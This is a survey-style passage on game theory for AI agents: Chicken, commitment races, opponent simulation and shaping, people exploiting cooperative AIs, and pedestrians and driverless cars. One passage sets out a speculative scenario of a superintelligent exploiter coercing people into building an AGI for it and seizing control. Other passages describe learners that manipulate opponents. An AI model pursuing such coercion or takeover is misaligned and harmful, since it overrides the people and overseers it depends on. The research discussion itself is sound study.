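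An agent that cooperates well may not bargain well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and they need only a reliable way to reach it, such as a conditional commitment. DiGiovanni calls this a collective action problem. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are efficient and the players disagree about which to choose. Better technology can make their commitments more reliable, but that may not resolve the disagreement.

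DiGiovanni nevertheless expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. Fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones because more opponents will accept them. He objects to how confidently others assume that this will always be enough.

### Could a superintelligence solve the problem easily?

In April 2025, the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argued that agents don't need to hurry. An agent can avoid simulating its opponent until it has decided what to commit to. Until then, it can think about bargaining for as long as it likes, provided its reasoning doesn't become too long for others to simulate.

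According to the post, the rock-like agents that win in thought experiments would be too stupid to have much power in reality, unless a more intelligent agent had created them. In that case, the real negotiation would be with their creator.

Two careful agents might still demand slightly too much. The post illustrates this with a pie that each side wants to divide almost equally. If both commit to taking 49 per cent, there is no conflict. If both commit to 51 per cent, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49 per cent. Each also destroys half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51. These punishments reinforce each other until each side has 47 per cent.

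The additional punishment discourages reckless demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70 per cent in the hope of meeting a weak opponent and still keep 49 per cent if it was wrong. But the punishment also makes larger disagreements extremely costly. If each side demands a share *d*, in per cent, the final share *x* satisfies:

*x* = (100 − *d*) − (*d* − *x*)/2, so *x* = 200 − 3*d*

Two demands of 60 per cent would leave each side with 20 per cent, and two demands of two thirds would leave nothing. The scheme therefore works well only if the agents already have very similar ideas about what is fair. According to the post, superintelligent agents should meet this condition because they would understand each other's biases.

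A day after publication, the post's author had become less confident and put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent in enough detail to be influenced. Three days later, the author described a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might sensibly decide to give way to any rock that committed before the rock could know about this decision. Giving way would avoid a crash and couldn't encourage anyone to become a rock, since the decision would apply only to agents that hadn't foreseen it. But agents that committed without thinking would then win, which recreates the incentive that started the race.

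Before the author described this flaw, a commenter had offered a different reason to refuse a rock's demand: refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If unfair bargainers often turned themselves into rocks and hid their origins, other agents would grow suspicious of all rocks and stop giving way to them, so the disguise would no longer work.

The post's author thought this might better explain how races could end fairly, but was less sure than before that they would. Refusal can deter a simple agent only if that agent can anticipate how a much more complex one will respond. The author suggested that the simple agent might do this without a full simulation if the complex agent's decisions rest on simple principles. Drescher's predictor does something similar when it correctly guesses that an agent will take both boxes.

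A reader suggested to DiGiovanni that people could perhaps leave the problem to superintelligent agents, if those agents are likely to find a solution. DiGiovanni replied that the first AGIs may get into commitment races before they have thought about the subject. Their designers might also make bad decisions that later systems can't undo, such as training a system to follow the fair policy without any other safeguards. He would leave most of the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable systems, but put something like safe Pareto improvements in place early to make any clash less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026.

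Kokotajlo suggested that an AGI could protect itself by studying bargaining in general and adopting a good policy before considering in detail what hostile agents might commit to. He expected AGIs to become much better than people at handling threats. Dai wasn't convinced, because AGIs that learn from people or defer to them might inherit their weaknesses. He noted that governments quite often negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Dai feared that a superintelligent exploiter could demand far more than any kidnapper, forcing its victims to build an AGI that served its goals and let it take control.

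## When does the more capable player come out ahead?

The superintelligent exploiter that Dai feared would be more capable than its victims because it could predict them, conceal what it knew, make credible commitments and perhaps change their payoffs. These abilities have very different effects in Chicken, and some undermine others.

### One ability at a time

Suppose the two drivers are equals, except that Column has one extra ability. Without it, they play the mixed equilibrium and each expect a payoff of 2.

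| Column's extra ability | Column's payoff | Row's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Predicts Row, and Row knows it | 1 | 4 |
| Predicts Row, who doesn't know it and swerves half the time | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Commits to going straight, and Row sees it | 4 | 1 |
| Moves first, and Row sees it | 4 | 1 |
| Waits until Row has moved | 1 | 4 |
| Can fine Row more than 3 for going straight | 4 | 1 |

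The player who adapts to the other loses, so Column wins when Row has to adapt. Prediction and patience help Column adapt, which is why Brams's omniscient player loses even if it can also wait. A commitment or a first move makes Row adapt instead. A fine also helps Column, by making swerving better for Row whatever Column does. The effect of being able to prove more theorems depends on what an agent does when it finds no proof.

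A player that can predict its opponent benefits from hiding this ability, but the ability is hard to hide for long. In the mixed equilibrium, the drivers take opposite actions in half of their meetings. A Column that predicts Row perfectly takes the opposite action every time. The probability of this happening by chance in ten meetings is less than one in a thousand, so Row would have good reason to suspect that Column can predict its actions. Column could avoid detection only by sometimes ignoring its prediction, and so giving up part of its gain.

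Declining to play helps Column only if it has an alternative that is better than swerving. On a narrow road, leaving amounts to swerving. But suppose Column can cancel the race beforehand, which gives each driver 2. If Column predicts that Row will go straight, it can then cancel and get 2 instead of 1. In the demand game, a machine with an outside offer of $4 would turn down any deal that left it with less. A human who knows this can safely demand only $5, which gives the machine an even split. Without the outside offer, the human could demand $9 despite the machine's skill at prediction.

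Prediction is more useful to a player who can also commit. Suppose that 30 per cent of drivers are stubborn and go straight whatever happens, while the rest give way to any commitment they can see. If Column always commits, it averages 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. If it can first tell which kind of driver it faces, it swerves for the stubborn ones and averages 3.1. With a crash payoff of −10, Column averages −0.2 without this knowledge and still 3.1 with it. The gain lasts only as long as the proportion of stubborn drivers stays the same. Once drivers learn that Column swerves for stubborn ones, they have a reason to become stubborn before Column looks.

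### Paying to simulate the other driver

So far, Column has had no choice about whether to predict Row. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) lets the predictor choose. One player can pay a cost *c* to simulate the other, learn exactly what the other will do, and make the best response. The simulated player either doesn't know whether a simulation has taken place or can't react to it. In practice, the cost might be the fee of a programmer who tests an AI system's code in a sandbox.

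In Chicken, this gives Column a third option:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight | Column simulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 − *c* |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 − *c* |

If Row is sure to go straight, Column can swerve without simulating and get 1. Simulating would lead to the same action and leave Column with 1 − *c*. Simulating is also no help if Row is sure to swerve. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium for any simulation cost of zero or more, because Column already knows what Row will do. Row can therefore still win by going straight, even though Column never simulates.

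Simulating can benefit Column only when Row's action is uncertain. If Row swerves with probability *q*, simulating gives Column 4*q* + (1 − *q*) − *c*, while acting without simulating gives the larger of 4*q* and 1 + 2*q*. Before subtracting *c*, simulating therefore gains Column the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, which is at most 1/2, when *q* = 1/2. If *c* is greater than 1/2, Column never simulates.

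If simulating Row lowers Column's payoff by an amount *c* between 0 and 1/2, a new equilibrium replaces the old mixed one. Column goes straight without simulating three quarters of the time and simulates one quarter of the time, while Row swerves with probability 1 − *c*. Row averages 1 from either action. Column averages 4(1 − *c*) from either of its options, and would get less by swerving without simulating. When *c* is 0.1, Row swerves 90 per cent of the time, Column averages 3.6, and they crash in 7.5 per cent of their meetings.

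Column, the player who can predict, does much better here than the payoff of 1 it gets when it is known to predict every time. But it mostly wins by going straight without simulating Row. Because Column occasionally does simulate Row and might give way, Row sometimes goes straight too. Row does this rarely, but often enough to make simulating worthwhile for Column.

In this equilibrium, Column simulates a quarter of the time, whatever amount is deducted from its payoff for simulating. Only Row's behaviour changes with the size of the deduction. Kovařík and colleagues find the same pattern in general, except at a limited number of values where the equilibrium changes abruptly. The pattern holds because the simulator's probabilities must keep the other player indifferent, and the deduction doesn't affect the other player's payoffs.

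If someone pays Column to simulate, Column always does so. Row then goes straight, and Column gets 1 plus the subsidy. Kovařík and colleagues mention Chicken as a game where such a subsidy might harm or benefit the simulator, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. A driver in Chicken expects 2 in the mixed equilibrium and only 1 as the lone swerver, so Column would need a subsidy of more than 1 to prefer the subsidized outcome to the mixed equilibrium. Chicken therefore does not fit their description of the mixed equilibrium in such games as worse for both players than either pure one.

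Being able to simulate the other player is more clearly useful when the problem is trust. In the paper's main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI system. If the system is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company may have told it to steal everything. Without simulation, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can simulate the system for $7,000, then in one equilibrium she simulates it five times in six and the company cheats 7 per cent of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Both want Alice to be able to trust the system, whereas two drivers in Chicken want a prediction to lead to opposite outcomes.

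The model assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate, that only one player can simulate, and that the simulator always makes the best response to what it sees. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption limits their results. In Chicken, it rules out a Column that simulates Row, sees that Row will go straight, and goes straight anyway to discourage others.

### An opponent with unpredictable randomness

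A simulator that knows a program's code perfectly may still be unable to predict the program's action, because the program can use a physical source of randomness. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) changes the model so that the simulator learns only the probabilities with which the program will act. In rock-paper-scissors, the simulator would learn that the opponent plays each move a third of the time, which would not help it choose a move.

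Each equilibrium of the original game, including the mixed one, then remains an equilibrium at any positive cost. If Row always submits the same randomising program, then in equilibrium Column already knows the program's probabilities and has no reason to pay to learn them. Column can learn something only if Row also varies which program it submits.

In Chicken, this destroys the equilibrium in which Column averaged 3.6. In that equilibrium, Row usually submitted a program that always swerves, and occasionally one that always goes straight. Column simulated Row's program 1/4 of the time and otherwise drove straight without looking. The program that always goes straight gets Row 4 when Column simulates and 0 when Column doesn't look, for an average of 1. Row can replace it with a program that swerves slightly less than half the time. When Column simulates this program, Column still does best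 to swerve, so Row gets about 3.5. When Column doesn't look, Row gets about 0.5. The average is about 3/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 3.5 = 1.25, so Row prefers the new program.

Column then gains almost nothing by simulating. Against a program that swerves about half the time, both of Column's actions give it an expected payoff of about 2, so it can go straight without simulating and do about as well. No equilibrium of the standard game involves simulation once Row can randomise this way. For simulation to be worthwhile, Row would have to submit some programs that are more likely to swerve and others that are more likely to go straight, and no mixed strategy for Column that includes simulation makes Row willing to submit both kinds.

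A good random number generator can therefore cancel the advantage of a much more powerful predictor. It doesn't guarantee that Row wins, because Column going straight and Row swerving is still one of the equilibria.

The trust game changes in a similar way. In the follow-up's version, Alice gains $20,000 if the company's program is honest and loses $100,000 if it steals. She will trust any program that is honest at least five times in six, so the company has no reason to offer more than that. At that rate she only breaks even before paying to simulate, so she walks away without simulating. Kovařík and colleagues also describe cases where unpredictability helps both sides. For example, a partner who must protect the proceeds of a joint project with a password can agree to the project only if the other partner can't predict the password.

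### Programs that learn from each other

Drivers who meet repeatedly may change their behaviour in response to the results. A player can then try to influence what the other learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) describes early experiments that combined shaping with prediction. Two programs played Chicken and adjusted themselves after each round. Each received 30 if both swerved and −30 if they crashed. If only one swerved, it received 0 and the other received 40.

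Each program could predict how the other would act against it. Like Oesterheld's program, it sometimes acted without a prediction, at least one time in a thousand, to avoid an endless loop. Four probabilities described each program: how often it used a prediction, and how often it swerved without one, after predicting that the other would swerve, and after predicting that the other would go straight. Each program started with nearly random probabilities and adjusted them 1,000 times. Hutter repeated each match 100 times.

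A naive learner adjusts its probabilities in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the opponent stayed the same. When two equally capable naive learners met, one learned always to go straight and the other always to swerve. Their average payoff was 20. Small differences in their starting settings decided which one went straight.

The more sophisticated learners used a method called LOLA ("Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness"). A LOLA learner calculates how the opponent will adjust next and takes this into account in its own adjustment. It also moves towards settings from which the opponent's learning will lead to more favourable behaviour by the opponent. All the programs learned at the same speed, but they could assume that the opponent would take a larger step than it really would. Assuming a step three times the real size, for example, amounts to looking about three steps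 ahead.

The average payoffs of the learner in each row after training were:

| Assumed step of the learner | Opponent assumes 1 | Opponent assumes 3 | Opponent assumes 10 | Opponent assumes 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

Looking further ahead helped a learner only while its forecasts were accurate. A learner that looked three steps ahead beat one that looked one step ahead, by 33.0 to 9.8. Learners that looked further than that did very badly, and one that assumed steps of 10 got nothing against an opponent that assumed steps of 1. Hutter explains that an opponent will not keep moving in its present direction for long, so a distant forecast is a poor guide.

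In a variant of LOLA designed to be more stable, one learner won by learning to ignore its predictions of its opponent and go straight regardless. Hutter compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

Two learners that both tried to shape each other could also crash when they looked far ahead using the simplified formulas from the original papers on these methods. When both are going straight, an ordinary learner would start to swerve, but each of these learners kept going straight because it predicted that the other would start swerving. When the learners used the exact formulas and looked equally far ahead, they averaged between 19.7 and 22.5, hardly more than two naive learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, learners that looked three steps ahead cooperated almost every time.

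### Language models, and learners in general

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) present what they describe as the first study of opponent shaping between large language model agents. Both agents used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and played several games, including repeated Chicken. One agent, a naive learner, updated itself after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated itself only after the opponent had done so five times. The shaper was trained to maximise its total payoff over that period, so it could profit from the way its behaviour changed the opponent's.

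Two naive learners averaged 2.00 each over ten training runs, and in each run one of them ended up yielding. A shaper consistently won, averaging 2.98 against its opponent's 1.01 over five runs. Early in training, it sharply reduced how often it swerved, and the opponent learned to give way. It did almost as well, averaging 2.95 against 1.05, when the opponent began by swerving only a quarter of the time. The shaper's summary of past play wasn't enough to explain the result, because an otherwise naive learner with a similar summary did not achieve it.

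The shaper won although it updated its policy less often than its opponent did. While the shaper's policy was fixed, the opponent had to adapt to it. The experiment doesn't show whether this would work between larger models, or between agents that can talk and reason before they move, because Garcia Segura and colleagues tested a single model and their agents could only choose one of two symbols.

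An agent can be open to shaping even after its training ends, because it may still adapt during a conversation or a game. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a wide variety of opponents. The agents learned to identify their opponent and make the best response within a single game. Weis and colleagues then stopped training one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent exploited the first agent's readiness to adapt, forcing it into unfair cooperation.

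When two such exploiters trained against each other, they became more cooperative. This is encouraging for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it may not happen in Chicken, where each driver wants to keep going straight and teach the other to swerve. Hutter found that mutual swerving could become the most common outcome between two LOLA learners that looked equally far ahead, but only at some intermediate distances. The evenly matched pairs in the table averaged at most 22.5, well short of the 30 they would have averaged if both had reliably swerved.

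Even a learner with strong mathematical guarantees can lose in this way. Over a long series of rounds, a no-regret learner does on average at least as well as the best single action would have done. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that any reasonable learning algorithm will learn the best response to an opponent that never changes. In Chicken, it learns to swerve for a driver who always goes straight, and it has no regret because going straight would have meant a crash every time.

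Against some no-regret learners, an opponent can get more by varying its behaviour than by committing to any one strategy. Hartline reports that a stricter guarantee, no swap regret, prevents this. Under this guarantee, the learner could not have done better by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it. This does not help the learner in Chicken, because the opponent can already get 4, the highest payoff in the table, by committing to going straight.

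*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) treats finding the best manipulation as a computational problem that can be hard. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies how a player can work out how to steer a learner by playing against it repeatedly. A player in Chicken needs little of this sophistication, because it can go straight until the other player gives way, provided that both can survive the crashes in the meantime.

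A standard algorithm that Hartline describes shows roughly how long this takes. It starts with equal weights on its two actions and increases each action's weight according to what that action would have earned. With the standard payoffs and a learning rate of 0.1, it swerves 95 per cent of the time after about 124 meetings with a driver who always goes straight. They crash about 29 times in all. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of −10, the same algorithm learns to swerve after only nine or ten crashes, because each one has a greater effect on its weights.

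### The weaker player's defence

A more capable player often wins by getting the weaker player to respond to its actions. The weaker player can therefore protect itself by not observing those actions, or by being unable to respond to them. Schelling's bargainer who can't receive messages is protected in this way, as is a program that acts without reading its opponent's code.

The more capable player may find it hard to act blindly. If simulating Row takes no effort, Column does at least as well by simulating as by acting blindly, whatever Row does. But Column loses if Row expects it to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues give a different game in which one player gets 2 if it can't simulate the other, but may get only 1 if it can do so effortlessly. This is because the other player switches to an action that would be a mistake against an opponent that wasn't simulating.

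Row, the weaker player, needs Column to know that Row will not respond to a commitment. If Column believes that Row is watching, it may commit, and then they crash. Column need not be certain that Row won't respond, however. Suppose that Row sees Column's commitment and swerves with probability *v*, and otherwise goes straight. Column expects 4*v* if it commits and gets 1 if it gives way, because Row then goes straight. Column should therefore give way if *v* is below 1/4, so Row must miss more than three quarters of commitments. If the crash payoff is −10 instead of 0, missing just over 21 per cent is enough.

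A learner can also make itself harder to teach by learning slowly. Suppose that a driver always goes straight in 100 meetings with the algorithm described above. At a learning rate of 0.1, the driver averages about 3.0. At a rate of 0.01, the algorithm is still going straight nearly half the time at the end, and the driver averages only about 2.1. But the slow learner also does worse, with its own average falling from about 0.74 to 0.53. Learning slowly helps it only if the prospect of so many crashes deters the other driver from trying to teach it.

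Being unable to respond doesn't protect a driver from an opponent who can't respond either, and it only partly protects the driver from a fine for going straight. A driver who can't change course will go straight despite the fine, but will have to pay it. If the fine is more than 3, the driver ends up with less than the 1 it would have got by swerving, even if the other driver swerves.

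## What do people and language models do in games of Chicken?

The players in the theory know the payoffs, work out what the opponent will do and act on it. People may also care about fairness or feel guilty about winning, and they may treat a machine differently from a person. Experiments can show how much these factors matter, although only some of them use Chicken itself.

### Do people yield less to a machine?

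In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had 204 people play Chicken once for money, 104 against another person and 100 against an AI agent. The players chose between two symbols without seeing each other's choice. They got 70 points each if both swerved and nothing if both went straight. If only one swerved, that player got 20 points and the other got 100. Each point was worth two cents.

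People swerved 69 per cent of the time against a person and 56 per cent of the time against the AI. The evidence for a difference is not very strong. The researchers' one-tailed test gave a p-value of 0.025, and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.05.

About 70 per cent of people expected the AI to swerve, and 67 per cent expected a person to. Among those who expected the other player to swerve, 43 per cent went straight against the AI, compared with 27 per cent against a person. People therefore did not go straight more often against the AI because they thought it was more likely to swerve.

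The AI swerved with the same probability as people who had played against people. Going straight therefore earned about 69 points on average against either kind of opponent, while swerving earned about 55. Most people swerved and so gave up money, but they swerved less often against the AI. At these rates, a person could expect about 59 points against another person and only 2 points more against the AI, because crashes rose from 9 to 14 per cent of meetings. The AI could expect about 50 points.

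The results also raise a doubt about commitment, which works only if the opponent swerves when it expects the other player to go straight. Of the 64 people who expected this, 27 went straight as well. Some may have been unsure of their guess, since with these payoffs, going straight has the higher expected payoff unless the other player is at least 60 per cent likely to go straight too. Nobody in the experiment could visibly commit to going straight, so it doesn't show how people would respond to such a commitment.

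The experiment also can't test Brams's paradox of omniscience, because the AI did not predict its opponent's choice and the instructions described it only as a system being developed to reason similarly to people. The experiment does show that some people are more willing to exploit a machine even when they think it is no more likely to yield than a person.

### Why people exploit machines, and where they don't

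The same researchers found a larger difference in the Trust game, where one player moves first. The first player can end the game with 30 points each, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first player with nothing. When the first player was a person, 75 per cent of second players chose the equal split, compared with only 34 per cent when it was an AI. The second players knew that the AI had already moved, so they could exploit it without risk.

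The researchers used the Stag Hunt to test whether people simply wanted to beat machines. In this game, a player who refuses to cooperate with a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than they would have scored by cooperating. People cooperated about as often with the AI as with other people, so a wish to win could not be the main reason.

Guilt is a more likely explanation. In another game, a partner could take a risk to help the participant without gaining from it. About 43 per cent of participants returned the favour to a person and 22 per cent to an AI, and those who exploited the AI felt less guilty. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may regard a person's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves something in return, but a machine's cooperation as just what someone programmed it to do.

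A later experiment suggests that this attitude depends on where people live. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier experiments. They used the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not Chicken. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated, which in Chicken means swerving:

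| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 69 | 56 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trust game, second player | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |
| Stag Hunt | 86 | 80 | Not tested | Not tested |

In Japan, the differences between human and AI partners were not statistically significant. Japanese players who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7. How well an agent does against people may therefore depend on local attitudes as well as its own abilities.

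The result for Chicken is also less secure than the one for the Trust game. In 2021, the researchers reported a second round of experiments in which 214 people played Chicken against an AI. Half learned that the AI earned money for an institution, and the rest received only a short description of the AI. Both groups still exploited the AI in the Trust game, but in Chicken people swerved more often than in the first round. The researchers attributed this partly to a weaker tendency to exploit the AI and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

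### Repeated games with learning programs

A machine that plays the same person repeatedly can respond to exploitation. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) began by comparing 25 algorithms in repeated games between programs. S++ performed best overall. It switches between simple strategies and drops those it estimates are unlikely to earn its target payoff, which it updates from past payoffs.

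When S++ plays Chicken against a copy of itself, it first tries to make the copy yield, then switches to fair cooperation when this fails. S++ learns to yield to Bully, a program that holds out for the outcome it prefers. This fits the theory that a good learner will yield to an opponent that never changes. Across all the games, Bully ranked third by average payoff in 100-round contests and tied for first in 50,000-round contests. But it ranked only 20th by worst results in the longest contests, which shows that being stubborn is risky when the opponent is unknown.

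In the researchers' final study, 66 volunteers played repeated Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a third game against each other or against S#, a version of S++ that can send and understand simple messages. The interface hid whether the partner was a person or a program. People seldom settled into cooperation with either kind of partner without messages, but the proportion of rounds in which both players cooperated doubled when messages were allowed.

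The argument that a driver's announcement tells the opponent nothing applies to a single race between strangers. In a repeated game, a player can compare what the partner promised with what the partner did. S# usually carried out the plans it proposed, while many people broke their promises. People were also more likely than S# to abandon established mutual cooperation, and those who did almost always earned less as a result.

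The doubling is an average over three games, so it doesn't give the size of the effect in Chicken. The study also hid the partner's identity, so it can't show whether people would cooperate as well with a program they recognised. Karpus and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew their partner was a machine. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them, so messages do more than speed up cooperation that would have happened anyway.

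People sometimes refuse to give way to a partner who demands too much. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched people with a partner who followed either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortioners did better than every person they faced, but earned less than the generous partners. People refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, which reduced their own payoffs but the extortioner's gains even more.

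This resembles Yudkowsky's rule of refusing an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable, although the participants acted out of concern for fairness rather than calculation. It is less clear whether they would do the same in Chicken, because a player who stops yielding to a driver who goes straight gets the worst payoff, whereas a player who stops cooperating with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma avoids it.

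### Pedestrians and driverless cars

Deroy, senior author on the 2021 experiments, applied their findings to roads in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*. She said that if nobody lets driverless cars join the traffic, they will create traffic jams of their own at the side. A pedestrian may have even more reason to take advantage of such a car, because the car can see the pedestrian step out and will stop. The car is in the same position as a driver in Chicken who waits for the opponent's final choice and then makes the best reply.

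Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, uses Chicken to analyse this case. He explained in an earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), that pedestrians often wait for cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and the driver may be drunk or not looking. A cautious driverless car that obeys the law removes this risk, so pedestrians can cross whenever they like, provided the car has enough room to brake.

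A small chance of a careless driver is enough to keep pedestrians on the pavement. Suppose a collision gives a pedestrian a payoff of −1,000 and the other payoffs are those of the standard game. If the car fails to stop with probability *e*, stepping out has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *e*) − 1,000*e*, and waiting has a payoff of 1. Stepping out is better only if *e* is below about 0.3 per cent, so pedestrians should wait if one driver in 200 would fail to stop, but step out if only one in 1,000 would.

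Pedestrians also need to know what kind of car is coming. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that while human-driven and driverless cars share the road, uncertainty about which is coming could make people wait. Suppose that one human driver in 100 would fail to stop, that driverless cars always stop, and that nobody can tell them apart. With the payoffs above, stepping out is worthwhile only when more than 70 per cent of cars are driverless. A roof label identifying driverless cars would therefore help pedestrians exploit them.

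Millard-Ball expects driverless cars to travel slowly through dense cities, which could encourage more people to walk and cycle. Cars might also exploit each other by cutting in front of vehicles that are sure to brake. He suggests that planners could either accept streets that favour pedestrians or put up fences and enforce jaywalking rules. Fines for jaywalking would work like a penalty for going straight in Chicken.

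The evidence that pedestrians already behave this way is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey of 493 people, in which Zhao and colleagues found that respondents had a greater intention to cross in front of driverless cars than in front of cars with human drivers, and thought doing so was less risky. But the survey measured only what people said they would do.

By contrast, *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians in near-collisions yielded more often to driverless cars than to cars with human drivers, possibly because they didn't know how the driverless cars would react. The figures come from encounters that a trained model generated, so they are only indirect evidence about real pedestrians. Pedestrians may also become more familiar with driverless cars over time, and Millard-Ball's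 argument is about pedestrians who have learned that the car will stop.

Video from real traffic shows a different difficulty. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier research on what the researchers called the "halting problem", in which a self-driving car stops and other road users can't tell whether it is yielding to them. A car that yields without making this clear may lose time even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

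### A car that sometimes refuses to yield

If a car always gives way, pedestrians have no reason to wait. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, studied what the car should do instead. In their model, Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point, each along a row of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two. Each loses time by moving slowly, but if neither slows down, they collide. They can signal only through their movements.

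The solution is a series of mixed equilibria in which each player becomes more likely to slow down as the two get closer. Once only one of them has slowed down, the other crosses first. Fox and colleagues conclude that even when both behave optimally, there must be some chance that neither slows down in time and they collide.

The same reasoning makes occasional refusal effective in the demand game. If a collision has a payoff of −1,000, pedestrians have a reason to wait when the car refuses to stop slightly more than 0.3 per cent of the time. Unlike a human driver, whose lapses are accidental, the car would have to refuse deliberately. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022) calls such collisions clearly undesirable and unethical, and warns that the law might regard a death caused by a deliberate programming decision as premeditated.

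The same review considers milder penalties, such as sounding the horn, spraying water or coming uncomfortably close. A milder penalty must be more frequent to have the same effect. If the pedestrian's payoff when the car refuses is only −10, the car must refuse more than 21 per cent of the time. This replaces a tiny risk of serious injury with many unpleasant encounters, and the review notes that the legal status of deliberately causing even minor harm to the public is unclear.

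According to the review, the party with more to lose from a collision should yield more often. This would favour heavy vehicles and might encourage people to buy them. But in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, making the crash worse for the pedestrian means the car must yield more often, because otherwise the pedestrian would no longer be willing to take the risk. The review's result therefore seems to depend on the method of selecting an equilibrium in Sequential Chicken.

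Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the model with a real one-person car. Each of 27 participants crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to walk in small steps. A passenger could stop the car at any moment. When a collision seemed possible, the car chose its speed at random according to the model.

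Pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer to the car, much as the model predicts. They went first in 57 per cent of the recorded conflicts, and the car went first in the rest. These figures don't show who would go first on a road, because the experimenter moved the car's starting point closer after the pedestrian went first and further away after the car did. The experiment also had no car that always yielded, so it can't show how much time the car's occasional refusals to yield saved.

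The model fitted best when the researchers assumed that avoiding a crash was worth only 3 seconds to the pedestrian. Soni and Fox suggest that participants may have been avoiding an invasion of their personal space as well as a collision. The participants also knew that the passenger could stop the car. The passenger made three emergency stops, and each time the participant admitted to testing the passenger on purpose and said they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. This is a small but direct example of people exploiting a machine because they knew it would stop.

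Earlier laboratory experiments gave a similar value of about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, where participants could experience a simulated collision, they behaved as if avoiding one was worth almost any delay. Experiments in a safe laboratory may therefore greatly underestimate how readily people yield to a credible threat on a real road.

### What language models do

There is little direct evidence on how language models play Chicken, because most tests use other games. The small models in the opponent-shaping experiment learned to win or yield through training on repeated Chicken, so their results are weak evidence of how a general-purpose model would play without such training.

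*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers a wider range of games, including ordinary Chicken, a version with a harsher penalty for crashing, and a demand game in which two players share 100 tokens. The overall finding is that models from different providers and generations play competitive games in increasingly similar ways but differ in how much they cooperate. If models also differ this way in Chicken, an opponent that knew which model it faced could use that to decide whether to go straight. Players choose simultaneously in both versions of Chicken, so these games can't test what a model does after it sees a commitment.

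Experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma give some idea of how models respond to an uncooperative opponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which three models cooperated at least as much as a typical person. By contrast, the paper describes GPT-4, now an old model, as particularly unforgiving. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner cooperated again.

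The same habit would do much more harm in Chicken. Never forgiving a player who always defects is the best response in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it would mean crashing every time into a driver who always goes straight.

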